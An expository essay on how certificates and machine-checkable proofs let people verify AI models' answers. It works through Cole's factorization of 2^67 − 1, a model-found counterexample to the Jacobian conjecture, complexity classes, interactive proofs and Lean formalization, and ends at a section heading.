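# Certifying the answers of AI models: what a checkable proof can establish and where it stops

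## What it means to certify an answer

A certificate is an object that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm that the answer is right without trusting whoever produced it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a long survey of certificates for computer programs, traces the idea back to a check on multiplication in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. Certificates matter more now that AI models answer hard questions in mathematics, programming and science, because the models are sometimes wrong and their wrong answers read much like their right ones.

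A solver, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, receives a question and returns an answer and a certificate. The solver need not be skilled or honest. A checker, which is a fixed procedure and usually a short program, reads all three and either accepts or rejects. The relation V(question, answer, certificate) is true exactly when the checker accepts.

V is useful because it has two properties, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the checker never accepts a wrong answer, whatever certificate it is given, including one that a dishonest solver built to deceive it or one that resulted from an honest mistake. Completeness means that every right answer has some certificate that the checker accepts. In the slides *Certifying Algorithms*, which share the survey's title, Mehlhorn combines the two properties in the statement that a certificate that passes exists if and only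 if the answer is right. Some checkers ask the solver random questions and allow a tiny chance of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents produce proofs for such checkers, and limits the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 2^−23, about one in eight million.

V must also be easy to compute, or the definitions admit useless checkers. A checker could ignore the certificate and solve the question again from scratch, which would be sound and complete but save no work. Or the certificate could be a full log of the solver's run. The log is easy to read through, but concluding from it that the answer is right requires first proving the solver correct, and certificates exist to avoid that proof. McConnell and colleagues exclude both cases by requiring that V be trivial to evaluate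 and that there be a simple proof that whatever V accepts is right. They admit that "trivial" and "simple" have no exact definition here and that judging a given case is partly a matter of taste. Complexity theorists use a cruder but more precise criterion, which counts a checker as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question.

### A factorization from 1903

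In the seventeenth century, Marin Mersenne claimed that 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, was prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, but according to PrimePages' *193707721* he did so without finding any of them. In October 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk on the number in New York. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), he worked out 2^67 − 1 by hand, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number, all without speaking.

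Here the question is whether 2^67 − 1 is composite, the answer is yes, and the certificate is the pair of factors. The checker accepts when both factors are larger than 1 and their product is the number in question. Without the first condition, it would accept any number, since every number is 1 times itself. A schoolchild can run this checker by hand, since multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit number takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The checker is sound because the product of two whole numbers above 1 is never prime, so it never accepts a prime, even if the certificate comes from a liar or a faulty program. It is complete because every composite number has such a pair by definition.

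Finding the two factors was much harder than checking them. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, began by searching the first sixteen million candidates for a factor of the right form, without success. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, because x² − y² always splits into (x − y)(x + y). A table of remainders limited the possible values of x to the series 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and k = 287 gave x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. Their difference and their sum are the two factors. Asked in 1911 how long the work had taken, Cole said "Three years of Sundays". Even in 1970, as Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, it was barely possible to factor "hard" numbers of 20 digits, and Cole's has 21. An ordinary computer now factors it almost at once, but for longer numbers, finding the factors is still much harder than checking them.

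The audience didn't have to follow the remainder tables or trust Cole to be careful. The multiplication shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but it doesn't show whether the two factors are themselves prime, so it would not fully answer someone who asked for the prime factorization. If Cole had miscopied a digit, the checker would have rejected his answer even though the number is composite. A rejection means that the answer or the certificate is bad, but it doesn't show which one.

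Cole's certificate consists of two numbers and contains no reasoning. Many answers can't be certified so compactly, and their certificates have to record the reasoning step by step. Such a certificate is called a proof witness. The usual example is a formal proof written for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks proofs mechanically.

### What resembles a certificate

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space by polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map moves every point back. The counterexample consists of three short formulas. Terence Tao explains how to check it in *A digestion of the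 Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), and no map can send that one point back to all three. Tao calls the verification extremely quick. He thinks brute force would hardly have found the example, since a typical map of this degree would have to satisfy some 1,300 equations with only 120 adjustable coefficients per polynomial. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map independently in Isabelle on the day of the announcement.

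This case is like Cole's. People mistake several things for certificates, including explanations. The formulas came without an explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, tries to supply one, but it accounts only for which terms appear in the formulas, not for their coefficients. Tao's article later offered a geometric explanation. The counterexample was already certain before either appeared. The reverse, a clear and satisfying explanation that leads to a false answer, is more common.

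A confidence score estimates the chance that an answer is right. Even if the score is well calibrated, so that answers scored at 97 percent are right 97 times in 100, it doesn't show which three are wrong. Cole had a similar kind of confidence before he found the factors. He wrote that when repeated attempts to break the remainders down into single primes fail, there is "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite. A confident tone is even less reliable. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange with Claude a couple of days after Alpöge's announcement. Asked what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found, Claude replied that the premise was not quite right and that no counterexample existed. Its training data presumably ended before the announcement, but nothing in the wording of the reply indicated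 this.

A solver's track record is not much better for certifying an answer. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both well-known twentieth-century mathematicians, each claimed a proof of the Jacobian conjecture, and that other people found subtle errors in both. A good record is a reason to be hopeful about someone's next proof, but it is evidence about their answers in general and doesn't reveal when a usually reliable solver has made a mistake.

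Tests come closer to certificates. A tester runs a program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known from another source, and a pass is evidence about those inputs. McConnell and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody can try every possible input or find the correct output for each by other means, so tests may miss bugs. A program that supplies certificates doesn't depend on known answers, so every run is a test, including the run whose result somebody needs.

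Certifying an answer is most likely to be confused with proving that a given model produced it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes zero-knowledge proofs of inference. These are cryptographic proofs, attached to each output, that a specific model produced it from specific inputs, and they don't reveal the model's weights or the inputs. A machine can check them, but they establish only where an answer came from. Had Anthropic attached one to Claude's reply about the Jacobian conjecture, the proof would have passed and the reply would still have been false. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) states that the "ground truth" in such a protocol is the model's own weights. These proofs are useful to a client who pays for a large model and suspects the provider of substituting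 a cheaper one, but the full version is slow. The paper cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Its own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a random sample of the computation, which gives up some soundness.

### Three questions about a certified answer

When a checker accepts a proof, three conditions must still hold before anyone should believe the answer. The conclusion must follow from the premises, which are the claims that the reasoning uses but does not establish. The certified statement must be the one that was asked about. And the premises must be true. A list of names is enough to show that some of these conditions can hold while others fail.

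Suppose the organizer of a conference wants to know whether anyone called Novak has registered for Tuesday. An assistant answers no and gives two neighbouring lines of the register as a certificate. Line 212 reads Nolan and line 213 reads Nowak. Any entry for Novak would have to be between them, and there are no entries there. The organizer can check this in seconds without reading the other six hundred names. The certificate depends on the premise that the register is in alphabetical order.

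Now suppose the two lines read Nolan and Norris. The register is the right one and it is in order, but Novak comes after Norris, so the conclusion about Novak does not follow from the gap between these lines. A checker that compares the names will catch the error.

Or suppose the lines read Nolan and Nowak, in the correct order, but they are in the register for Monday. The argument is valid and its premise is true, but it answers a question the organizer didn't ask. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls a valid derivation of this kind a "confidently wrong certificate". The name is apt because the check succeeds and so gives no warning.

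In the last case, the register is Tuesday's and the assistant reported its lines correctly, but the receptionist wrote the late registrations at the bottom, and Novak is on the final line. The reasoning from the premise is valid, but the answer is false because the premise is false.

This example is an everyday version of one in McConnell and colleagues, who use binary search, the standard method for looking something up in a sorted list. Under their formal definition, an accepted certificate shows that either the answer is right or the input violated its precondition, but it need not show which. The organizer could avoid relying on the premise by reading the register from top to bottom, but then the short certificate would save no time. This is at least possible with a list, whereas reading the certificate cannot confirm premises about a patient, a bridge or a contract.

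### Open-ended questions

A question is open-ended if no procedure fixed in advance determines which answers are acceptable, and answers to such a question cannot be certified. Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists such a procedure first among the characteristics of a well structured problem, requiring "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanizable process for applying it. Finding a proof in formal logic meets this condition once a mechanical proof checker exists. Designing a house does not, because the architect begins with no definite test of a good design, and new possibilities, such as a geodesic dome or walls of ice, can arise at any point and change the task.

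A hard question is not necessarily open-ended. Factoring a thousand-digit number is far harder than naming a boat, but only naming the boat is open-ended. Chess is an intermediate case. Simon notes that a best move exists in principle, but computing it is out of reach, so a chess program maximizes an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may lose the game.

Simon did not think the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems was firm. In his view, problems in the world are ill structured, and they become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. That seems right, and it bears on the second of the three questions. A client who asks for a good house may get a proof that the plans meet forty written requirements. The proof can be perfect and the house still dreary, because whoever wrote the requirements left out some of what makes a house good.

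### A solver more capable than its overseer

Certificates matter most when the person who must decide whether to act on an answer could not have produced it. A teacher marking long division can redo the sum, but someone overseeing an AI model that is better at mathematics or engineering than any available reviewer cannot redo its work, and a second opinion helps only if the second expert can follow that work. McConnell and colleagues observed that certificates allow the use of methods "beyond the competence of the user to understand". The user has to see why this certificate proves this answer, but need not understand how the solver found it or why such certificates exist at all.

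The theory of interactive proofs rests on the same imbalance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a powerful prover that makes a claim and a weaker verifier that questions it, with the verifier modelled as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. The assumption of exact checking fails for a judge, meaning a person or model that assesses an answer by its own understanding. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the verifier may reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones when it works near the limit of its competence.

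Even with an exact checker, protection against wrong answers is a different kind of property from the model's ability to prove correct ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes this point about self-proving models, which researchers train to convince a fixed verifier of each answer. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is an average over some range of inputs. A better solver therefore gets more answers certified, but no model, however weak or deceptive, can get a wrong answer accepted.

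Completeness also does not guarantee that the solver will find the certificate. Shu and colleagues gave AI agents 100 tasks in which the claim was always true and the agent had to prove it to a checker, with a time limit of 600 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 62 on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra on about 41. Forty of the tasks required several rounds of exchange with the checker, and Sol failed 16 of these in the run that the researchers analysed closely. In 8 of those 16, it identified the right method but did not deliver a proof that the checker accepted.

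## Which kinds of question have short certificates

Cole could show that 2^67 − 1 is composite by writing down two factors. If the number had been prime, he would have had nothing comparable to write down. Many other questions have the same imbalance. A solver can prove that some x has a property by producing that x, but to prove that no such x exists, the solver has to rule out every candidate, and there may be far too many to list.

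### Tours, NP and co-NP

Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 20 towns and return to the first, and wants to know whether any tour is shorter than 900 km. If there is one, the tour itself is the certificate. The checker confirms that it includes every town once, adds up the 20 distances and compares the total with 900. If there is none, the obvious certificate is a list of all tours with their lengths. But there are about 6 × 10^16 tours, and a computer checking a billion per second would need almost two years.

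A family of yes-or-no questions is in the class NP if it has a polynomial-time checker that accepts some certificate of polynomial length whenever the answer is yes, and accepts nothing when the answer is no. The class co-NP is defined the same way, but with short certificates for the answer no. "Is there a tour shorter than k?" is in NP and "Is every tour at least k long?" is in co-NP, because a single tour shorter than k proves that the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second.

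The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. It lies inside both NP and co-NP, since the checker can work out the answer and ignore the certificate. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported at the end of November that whether P equals NP was still an open question and that most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ. Days earlier, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had independently proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials.

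For certificates, it matters more whether NP equals co-NP. If it does, which most researchers doubt, every "there is no" claim of this type has a short certificate. A computer can quickly translate any other NP question into the tour question, so a general scheme of short certificates for "no shorter tour exists" would provide them for all of co-NP.

Particular maps can still be easy. Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a square with sides of 10 km. Every tour uses two roads at each town, each at least 10 km long. Adding these lengths over the four towns gives at least 80 km and counts each road twice, so every tour is at least 40 km long. The route around the edge is exactly 40 km long, so it is the shortest. The same argument gives a weak bound for two groups of three towns, with 1 km between towns in the same group and 100 km between towns in different groups. It proves only that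 every tour is at least 6 km long, while the shortest is 204 km because a tour has to cross the gap twice.

### Proving that nothing does better

An argument of this kind always succeeds for linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Suppose a workshop makes x kilograms of one product and y kilograms of another and wants to maximize x + y. The limit on machine time is x + 2y ≤ 4, the limit on raw material is 3x + y ≤ 6, and neither amount can be negative. The plan x = 8/5, y = 6/5 uses up both resources and gives a total of 14/5.

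The plan proves that 14/5 is possible. That no plan exceeds 14/5 is a claim about infinitely many plans, yet the two numbers 2/5 and 1/5 are enough to prove it. The checker multiplies the machine-time restriction by 2/5 and the raw-material restriction by 1/5, and adds the results:

2/5 (x + 2y) + 1/5 (3x + y) ≤ 2/5 · 4 + 1/5 · 6

The left side simplifies to x + y and the right side to 14/5. Every permitted plan satisfies both restrictions, so it also satisfies their sum.

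Other multipliers give bounds that are true but weaker. Multipliers of 1 and 0, for instance, give x + y ≤ x + 2y ≤ 4. In general, non-negative multipliers u and v prove that x + y ≤ 4u + 6v as long as u + 3v and 2u + v are both at least 1. Finding the u and v that give the smallest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. By the duality theorem, the best value of the dual equals the best value of the original program whenever the original has one. Every optimal plan therefore has a certificate with one number per restriction.

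The guarantee no longer holds if the workshop can make only whole kilograms. The best total is then 2, but the multipliers still prove only that it is at most 14/5. Here the checker can round 14/5 down to 2, because the total must be a whole number. Larger problems may need many steps of combining and rounding, and for some families of problems the number of steps grows exponentially.

### Primes and certifying algorithms

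Primality is another "there is no" claim with a short certificate, which Vaughan Pratt described in 1975. To certify that 229 is prime, the solver supplies the number 6 and the factorization 228 = 2² × 3 × 19. The checker confirms that 6^228 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 229. It then divides 228 by 2, 3 and 19 to get the exponents 114, 76 and 12, and confirms that 6^114, 6^76 and 6^12 leave remainders of 228, 134 and 165 when divided by 229.

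The smallest positive exponent for which a power of 6 leaves remainder 1 on division by 229 must divide 228. If it were less than 228, it would also divide 114, 76 or 12, so 6^114, 6^76 or 6^12 would leave 1 too. None of them does, so the first 228 powers of 6 all leave different remainders. These remainders are the numbers from 1 to 228, and none of them shares a factor greater than 1 with 229. So 229 has no factor among them except 1.

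The argument works only if 2, 3 and 19 are prime. Suppose a solver claims that 85 is prime and supplies the number 4 and the factorization 84 = 6 × 14, treating 6 and 14 as primes. Dividing 4^84 by 85 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing 4^14 or 4^6 by 85 leaves 16. A checker that didn't test whether 6 and 14 are prime would accept the claim, although 85 = 5 × 17. Pratt's certificate therefore includes a smaller certificate for each factor, then for the factors used in those certificates, continuing down to 2. Its total length grows only about as fast as the square of the number of digits in the prime being certified. Cole could also have certified that his two factors were prime by supplying such a certificate for each.

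Finding a Pratt certificate can be hard because it requires factoring n − 1. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test that put primality in P, so it does not strictly need a certificate. In practice, checking a certificate is still faster than running their test.

McConnell and colleagues call a program a certifying algorithm if it returns a certificate with every answer. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor needs only a small extension to become one. For 1001 and 357, the extended version returns 7 together with the equation 5 × 1001 − 14 × 357 = 7. The checker confirms that the equation holds and that 7 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 7, so no common divisor is larger than 7.

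Some certifying algorithms return one type of certificate when the answer is yes and another when it is no. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If this is possible, the program returns a seating plan. If it isn't, the program returns a ring with an odd number of guests, say five, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Going around the ring, the guests must alternate between tables, which puts the fifth guest at the same table as the first, although those two have also quarrelled. Such a ring exists whenever there is no seating plan. With three tables the problem becomes as hard as the tour problem, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every impossible guest list.

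### Proofs that a formula cannot be satisfied

Engineers and mathematicians often translate a question into a logical formula and ask whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. If one does, that assignment is the certificate. Otherwise, the certificate must be a proof that no such assignment exists.

No choice of true or false for a and b satisfies all four of the conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". The first two imply that a is true, since b can satisfy only one of them. The last two imply in the same way that a is false, which is a contradiction. Each step uses a rule called resolution, which combines two conditions, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and drops that variable. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rule.

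The steps are simple, but a proof may need very many of them. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution takes exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Stronger rules give short proofs of the same fact. But nobody has found efficiently checkable rules that give a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula, and such rules exist if and only if NP equals co-NP.

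The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is an extreme case. It asks whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². This is possible when n is 7,824, and a list of colours smaller than a kilobyte proves it. It is impossible when n is 7,825. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved this in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, using 800 processor cores for about two days. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, but they published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can rebuild it.

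Checking a proof like this can take longer than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) tests a formally verified checker on a new proof of the same result, divided into a million cases. Solving the cases took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof into a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. A certificate of this size saves no work, but it means a reader has to trust only the checker and the translation of the problem into a formula, not the complicated search programs.

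### Random checks and questions

A checker that tolerates a small chance of error can often use a much shorter certificate. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) without any certificate. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the checker draws a column r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes 3n² multiplications.

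Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Suppose the solver returns C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the 51 should be 50. For r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. Drawing (1, 1) also exposes the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. For any matrices, at least half of the possible columns expose a wrong product, so the probability that 20 independent draws all miss it is at most one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, those draws take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the school method. The solver must not have access to the draws in advance. If it could predict that the checker would use only (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

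Randomness achieves more when the checker can also ask questions. Suppose a dishonest solver claims that no choice of true and false satisfies the formula "x and not y". The checker writes 1 for true and 0 for false and turns the formula into the polynomial g(x, y) = x(1 − y). Adding up g over the four combinations of 0 and 1 counts the choices that satisfy the formula. The correct count is 1, and the solver claims 0. The exchange then runs as follows:

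1. The checker asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The honest reply is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would give the lie away. The solver replies with the polynomial that is 0 everywhere.
2. The checker draws a random number for x, say 37. The solver is now committed to the claim that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) is 0, although it is 37.
3. The checker asks for g(37, y) as a polynomial in y, and the solver again replies with 0.
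4. The checker draws y = 5 and computes g(37, 5) = 37 × (−4) = −148 without help. This is not 0, so it rejects.

These replies would have succeeded only if the checker had drawn 0 for x or 1 for y, which is very unlikely when it draws from a billion numbers. Other false replies would succeed at other values, but in this example at most one value works in each round. A formula with 300 variables has more possible choices than the observable universe has atoms, yet the exchange takes only 300 rounds. But the solver may need an enormous amount of computation to reply honestly.

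Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 and proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE. The class includes all of NP and co-NP, so the claim that no shorter tour exists has an interactive proof, although nobody knows of a short written proof.

A probabilistically checkable proof is a written text, like an ordinary proof, but the checker reads only a few randomly chosen bits of it. This doesn't work for ordinary proofs, because one false line in ten thousand makes the proof invalid, and a checker who reads ten lines will probably miss it. According to the PCP theorem of 1992, every claim in NP has a proof in a redundant format that spreads errors out. Any attempt to prove a false claim in this format contains so many errors that reading a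 fixed number of random bits, however long the proof is, exposes it at least half the time. The solver has to fix the whole text before it learns which bits the checker will read.

### Models trained to convince a checker

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, study how to train self-proving models, which act as the solver in an interactive proof with a fixed checker. The paper defines a model's verifiability as the probability that it convinces the checker of its answer to a question drawn from a given distribution. If the verifiability is β and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

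In transcript learning, one of the paper's two training methods, the model learns to reproduce records of exchanges that the checker accepted. These records may be hard to obtain, since somebody must already be able to produce the certificates. One remedy is to build certificates backwards. The hard part of a Pratt certificate for a large prime p is factoring p − 1, but a researcher can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no records. The model answers the checker's questions, and the training procedure adjusts it only after exchanges that the checker accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning.

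*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* tests the idea on greatest common divisors, for which the certificate is an equation like the one for 1001 and 357. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, a model trained on annotated transcripts reached a verifiability of 96 percent. Checking the equation involves no chance, so at least 96 percent of the answers were right. The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer and prove its answers at the same time, but the task is simple arithmetic with a well-known certificate. Using quick checks to oversee much more capable models would depend on finding checkers for far harder tasks.

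### A counterexample found by a model

Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture answers a much harder question. The conjecture is a claim about infinitely many maps, so a single exception refutes it. This exception sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check by hand that the formulas give the same output at two different points. At (0, 0, −1/4), they reduce to z, 0 and 0, which gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

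The determinant takes a little longer to check. Near the origin the formulas behave like z, y and 2x, so the determinant there is −2. To check that it is −2 everywhere, the checker can either expand a polynomial whose degree, as Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, could have been as high as 18, or evaluate the determinant at random points, much as Freivalds checks a matrix product. If the determinant were not −2 everywhere, it would still equal −2 at a random point with coordinates from a range of a billion numbers with a probability of at most 18 in a billion. Ramos and colleagues removed even that doubt with an Isabelle proof. They also added coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, which gives a counterexample in every dimension above three.

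The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Two formulas could disprove it if it is false, but a proof would have to cover infinitely many maps. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero, had the same imbalance. A single zero in the wrong place would have refuted it, but the proof that Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

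### Questions that outrun every checker

Before July 2026, nobody could have said how long a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture might be. NP requires a limit on certificate length. Without that limit, the definition describes the larger class of semi-decidable questions. For these, a checker that always finishes accepts some certificate exactly when the answer is yes, but the certificate can be any length. The standard example is whether a given computer program ever stops. If it stops after five million steps, that number is a certificate, and the checker confirms it by running the program for five million steps.

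No checker for the claim that a program never stops is both sound and complete. If there were one, a computer could find out whether any program stops by running the program while trying all possible certificates one after another. Eventually, either the program would stop or a certificate would pass. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this question for every program. Given such a method, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own text and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

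Questions of this type are called undecidable, a term that applies to a whole family of questions, though individual members may be easy. For example, a program that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number never stops, and the proof takes one line. Turing's result means only that every sound checker leaves some programs that never stop without a certificate. Whether two formal statements are equivalent is also undecidable in general, which limits any automatic check of a translation.

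Whether a statement follows from given axioms is semi-decidable, with the proof as the certificate. For axioms strong enough to include arithmetic, no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a computer could try every proof up to that bound and so decide what is provable, which is impossible. The question is in NP if the asker limits the proof to n symbols and allows the checker time polynomial in n.

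Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has statements that are independent of the axioms, meaning they can be neither proved nor refuted from them. If an independent statement has the form "no x has property P", where a program can test each x for P, then it must be true, because exhibiting an x with the property would refute it. The system nevertheless contains no certificate for the statement.

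This reasoning does not extend to the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Here there is no x that a program could test. Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither refute nor prove the hypothesis. A solver can certify that the hypothesis is independent of those axioms, but this doesn't establish whether it is true. If the solver added an axiom that decides the matter, a checker would accept a proof based on it, but the proof would give no reason to believe the new axiom.

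## How a mathematical argument becomes a proof that a machine can check

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, who can fill in the steps the author leaves out. A checker can't do that, so a proof witness for a mathematical claim has to include every step. David Hilbert defined this kind of formal proof about a hundred years ago. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition, in which a formal proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each entry is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". A checker can verify the list by comparing symbols, without any mathematical insight.

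Most proofs would be very long in this form. A proof assistant lets people or models write in a more convenient language and expands what they write into elementary steps. Its kernel, a small part of the software, checks those steps and accepts or rejects the proof. If a mistake elsewhere in the software produces a bad step, the kernel should reject it. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released as open source in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

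### A theorem in Lean

This is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem no_largest : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The text between the first colon and the sign := is the statement. It means that for every natural number n there is a natural number m with n < m, so no natural number is the largest. The second line is the proof.

In many programming languages, every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and the compiler reports an error if a programmer puts text where a number should be. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type. A false statement is a type with no terms.

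The term in the second line is a function that takes any number n, so one line covers infinitely many numbers. It returns a pair, because a proof that some m exists consists of a particular m and a proof that it works. Here m is n + 1. The second item, Nat.lt_add_one n, comes from Lean's library and has the type n < n + 1, which is what the pair needs. To check the proof, the kernel works out the type of the whole term and compares it with the statement. If m were n instead, the second item would need the type n < n, and Lean would reject the proof because the types don't match. In Lean, Cole's certificate would similarly consist of his two factors, with proofs that both are larger than 1 and that their product is 2^67 − 1.

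### From a sketch to an accepted proof

Suppose a model has to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It first needs a formal statement of the claim, which is easy to write here and already exists for many famous open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, took 50 of its statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Some questions first have to be turned into claims that a model can prove or disprove. One problem asks for the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark contains three separate statements, one for each value.

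Next the model sketches an argument that factors the polynomial and then examines the sign of each factor. It splits the sketch into two lemmas, which are smaller statements that together imply the theorem. The first says that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the second says that this product is never negative for the permitted values of x. In place of each proof the model writes "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. This lets the model confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before it tries to prove them.

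Now it tries to fill the gaps. For the first lemma it uses a tactic, which is a command that constructs a proof term for the kernel to check. The tactic called ring proves equations by ordinary algebra, but here it fails, and the error message shows the equation that remains unproved. Trying x = 0 explains why. The polynomial is 1 there and the product is −1, so the lemma is false and no further attempt could have proved it. The model corrects the factorization to (x − 1)²(x + 1), changes the second lemma to match, and assembles the pieces:

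```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  have h2 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) h2
```

The wrong factorization comes from *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), who use it to distinguish two tasks that people often confuse, finding some proof of a fixed statement and translating a written argument. They gave ChatGPT-6 a written "proof" containing the error and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. It had proved the statement but failed to translate the argument, so anyone who took the accepted Lean code as evidence for the written version would have been misled.

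Even a correct proof can become a different proof when it is translated into Lean. Bastounis and his co-authors also supplied a valid proof that, for a real symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² never add up to a negative number. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A is diagonal. The Lean proof is also valid, but it skips that step and uses the fact that the diagonal entries of A² add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

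### Searching for proofs of open conjectures

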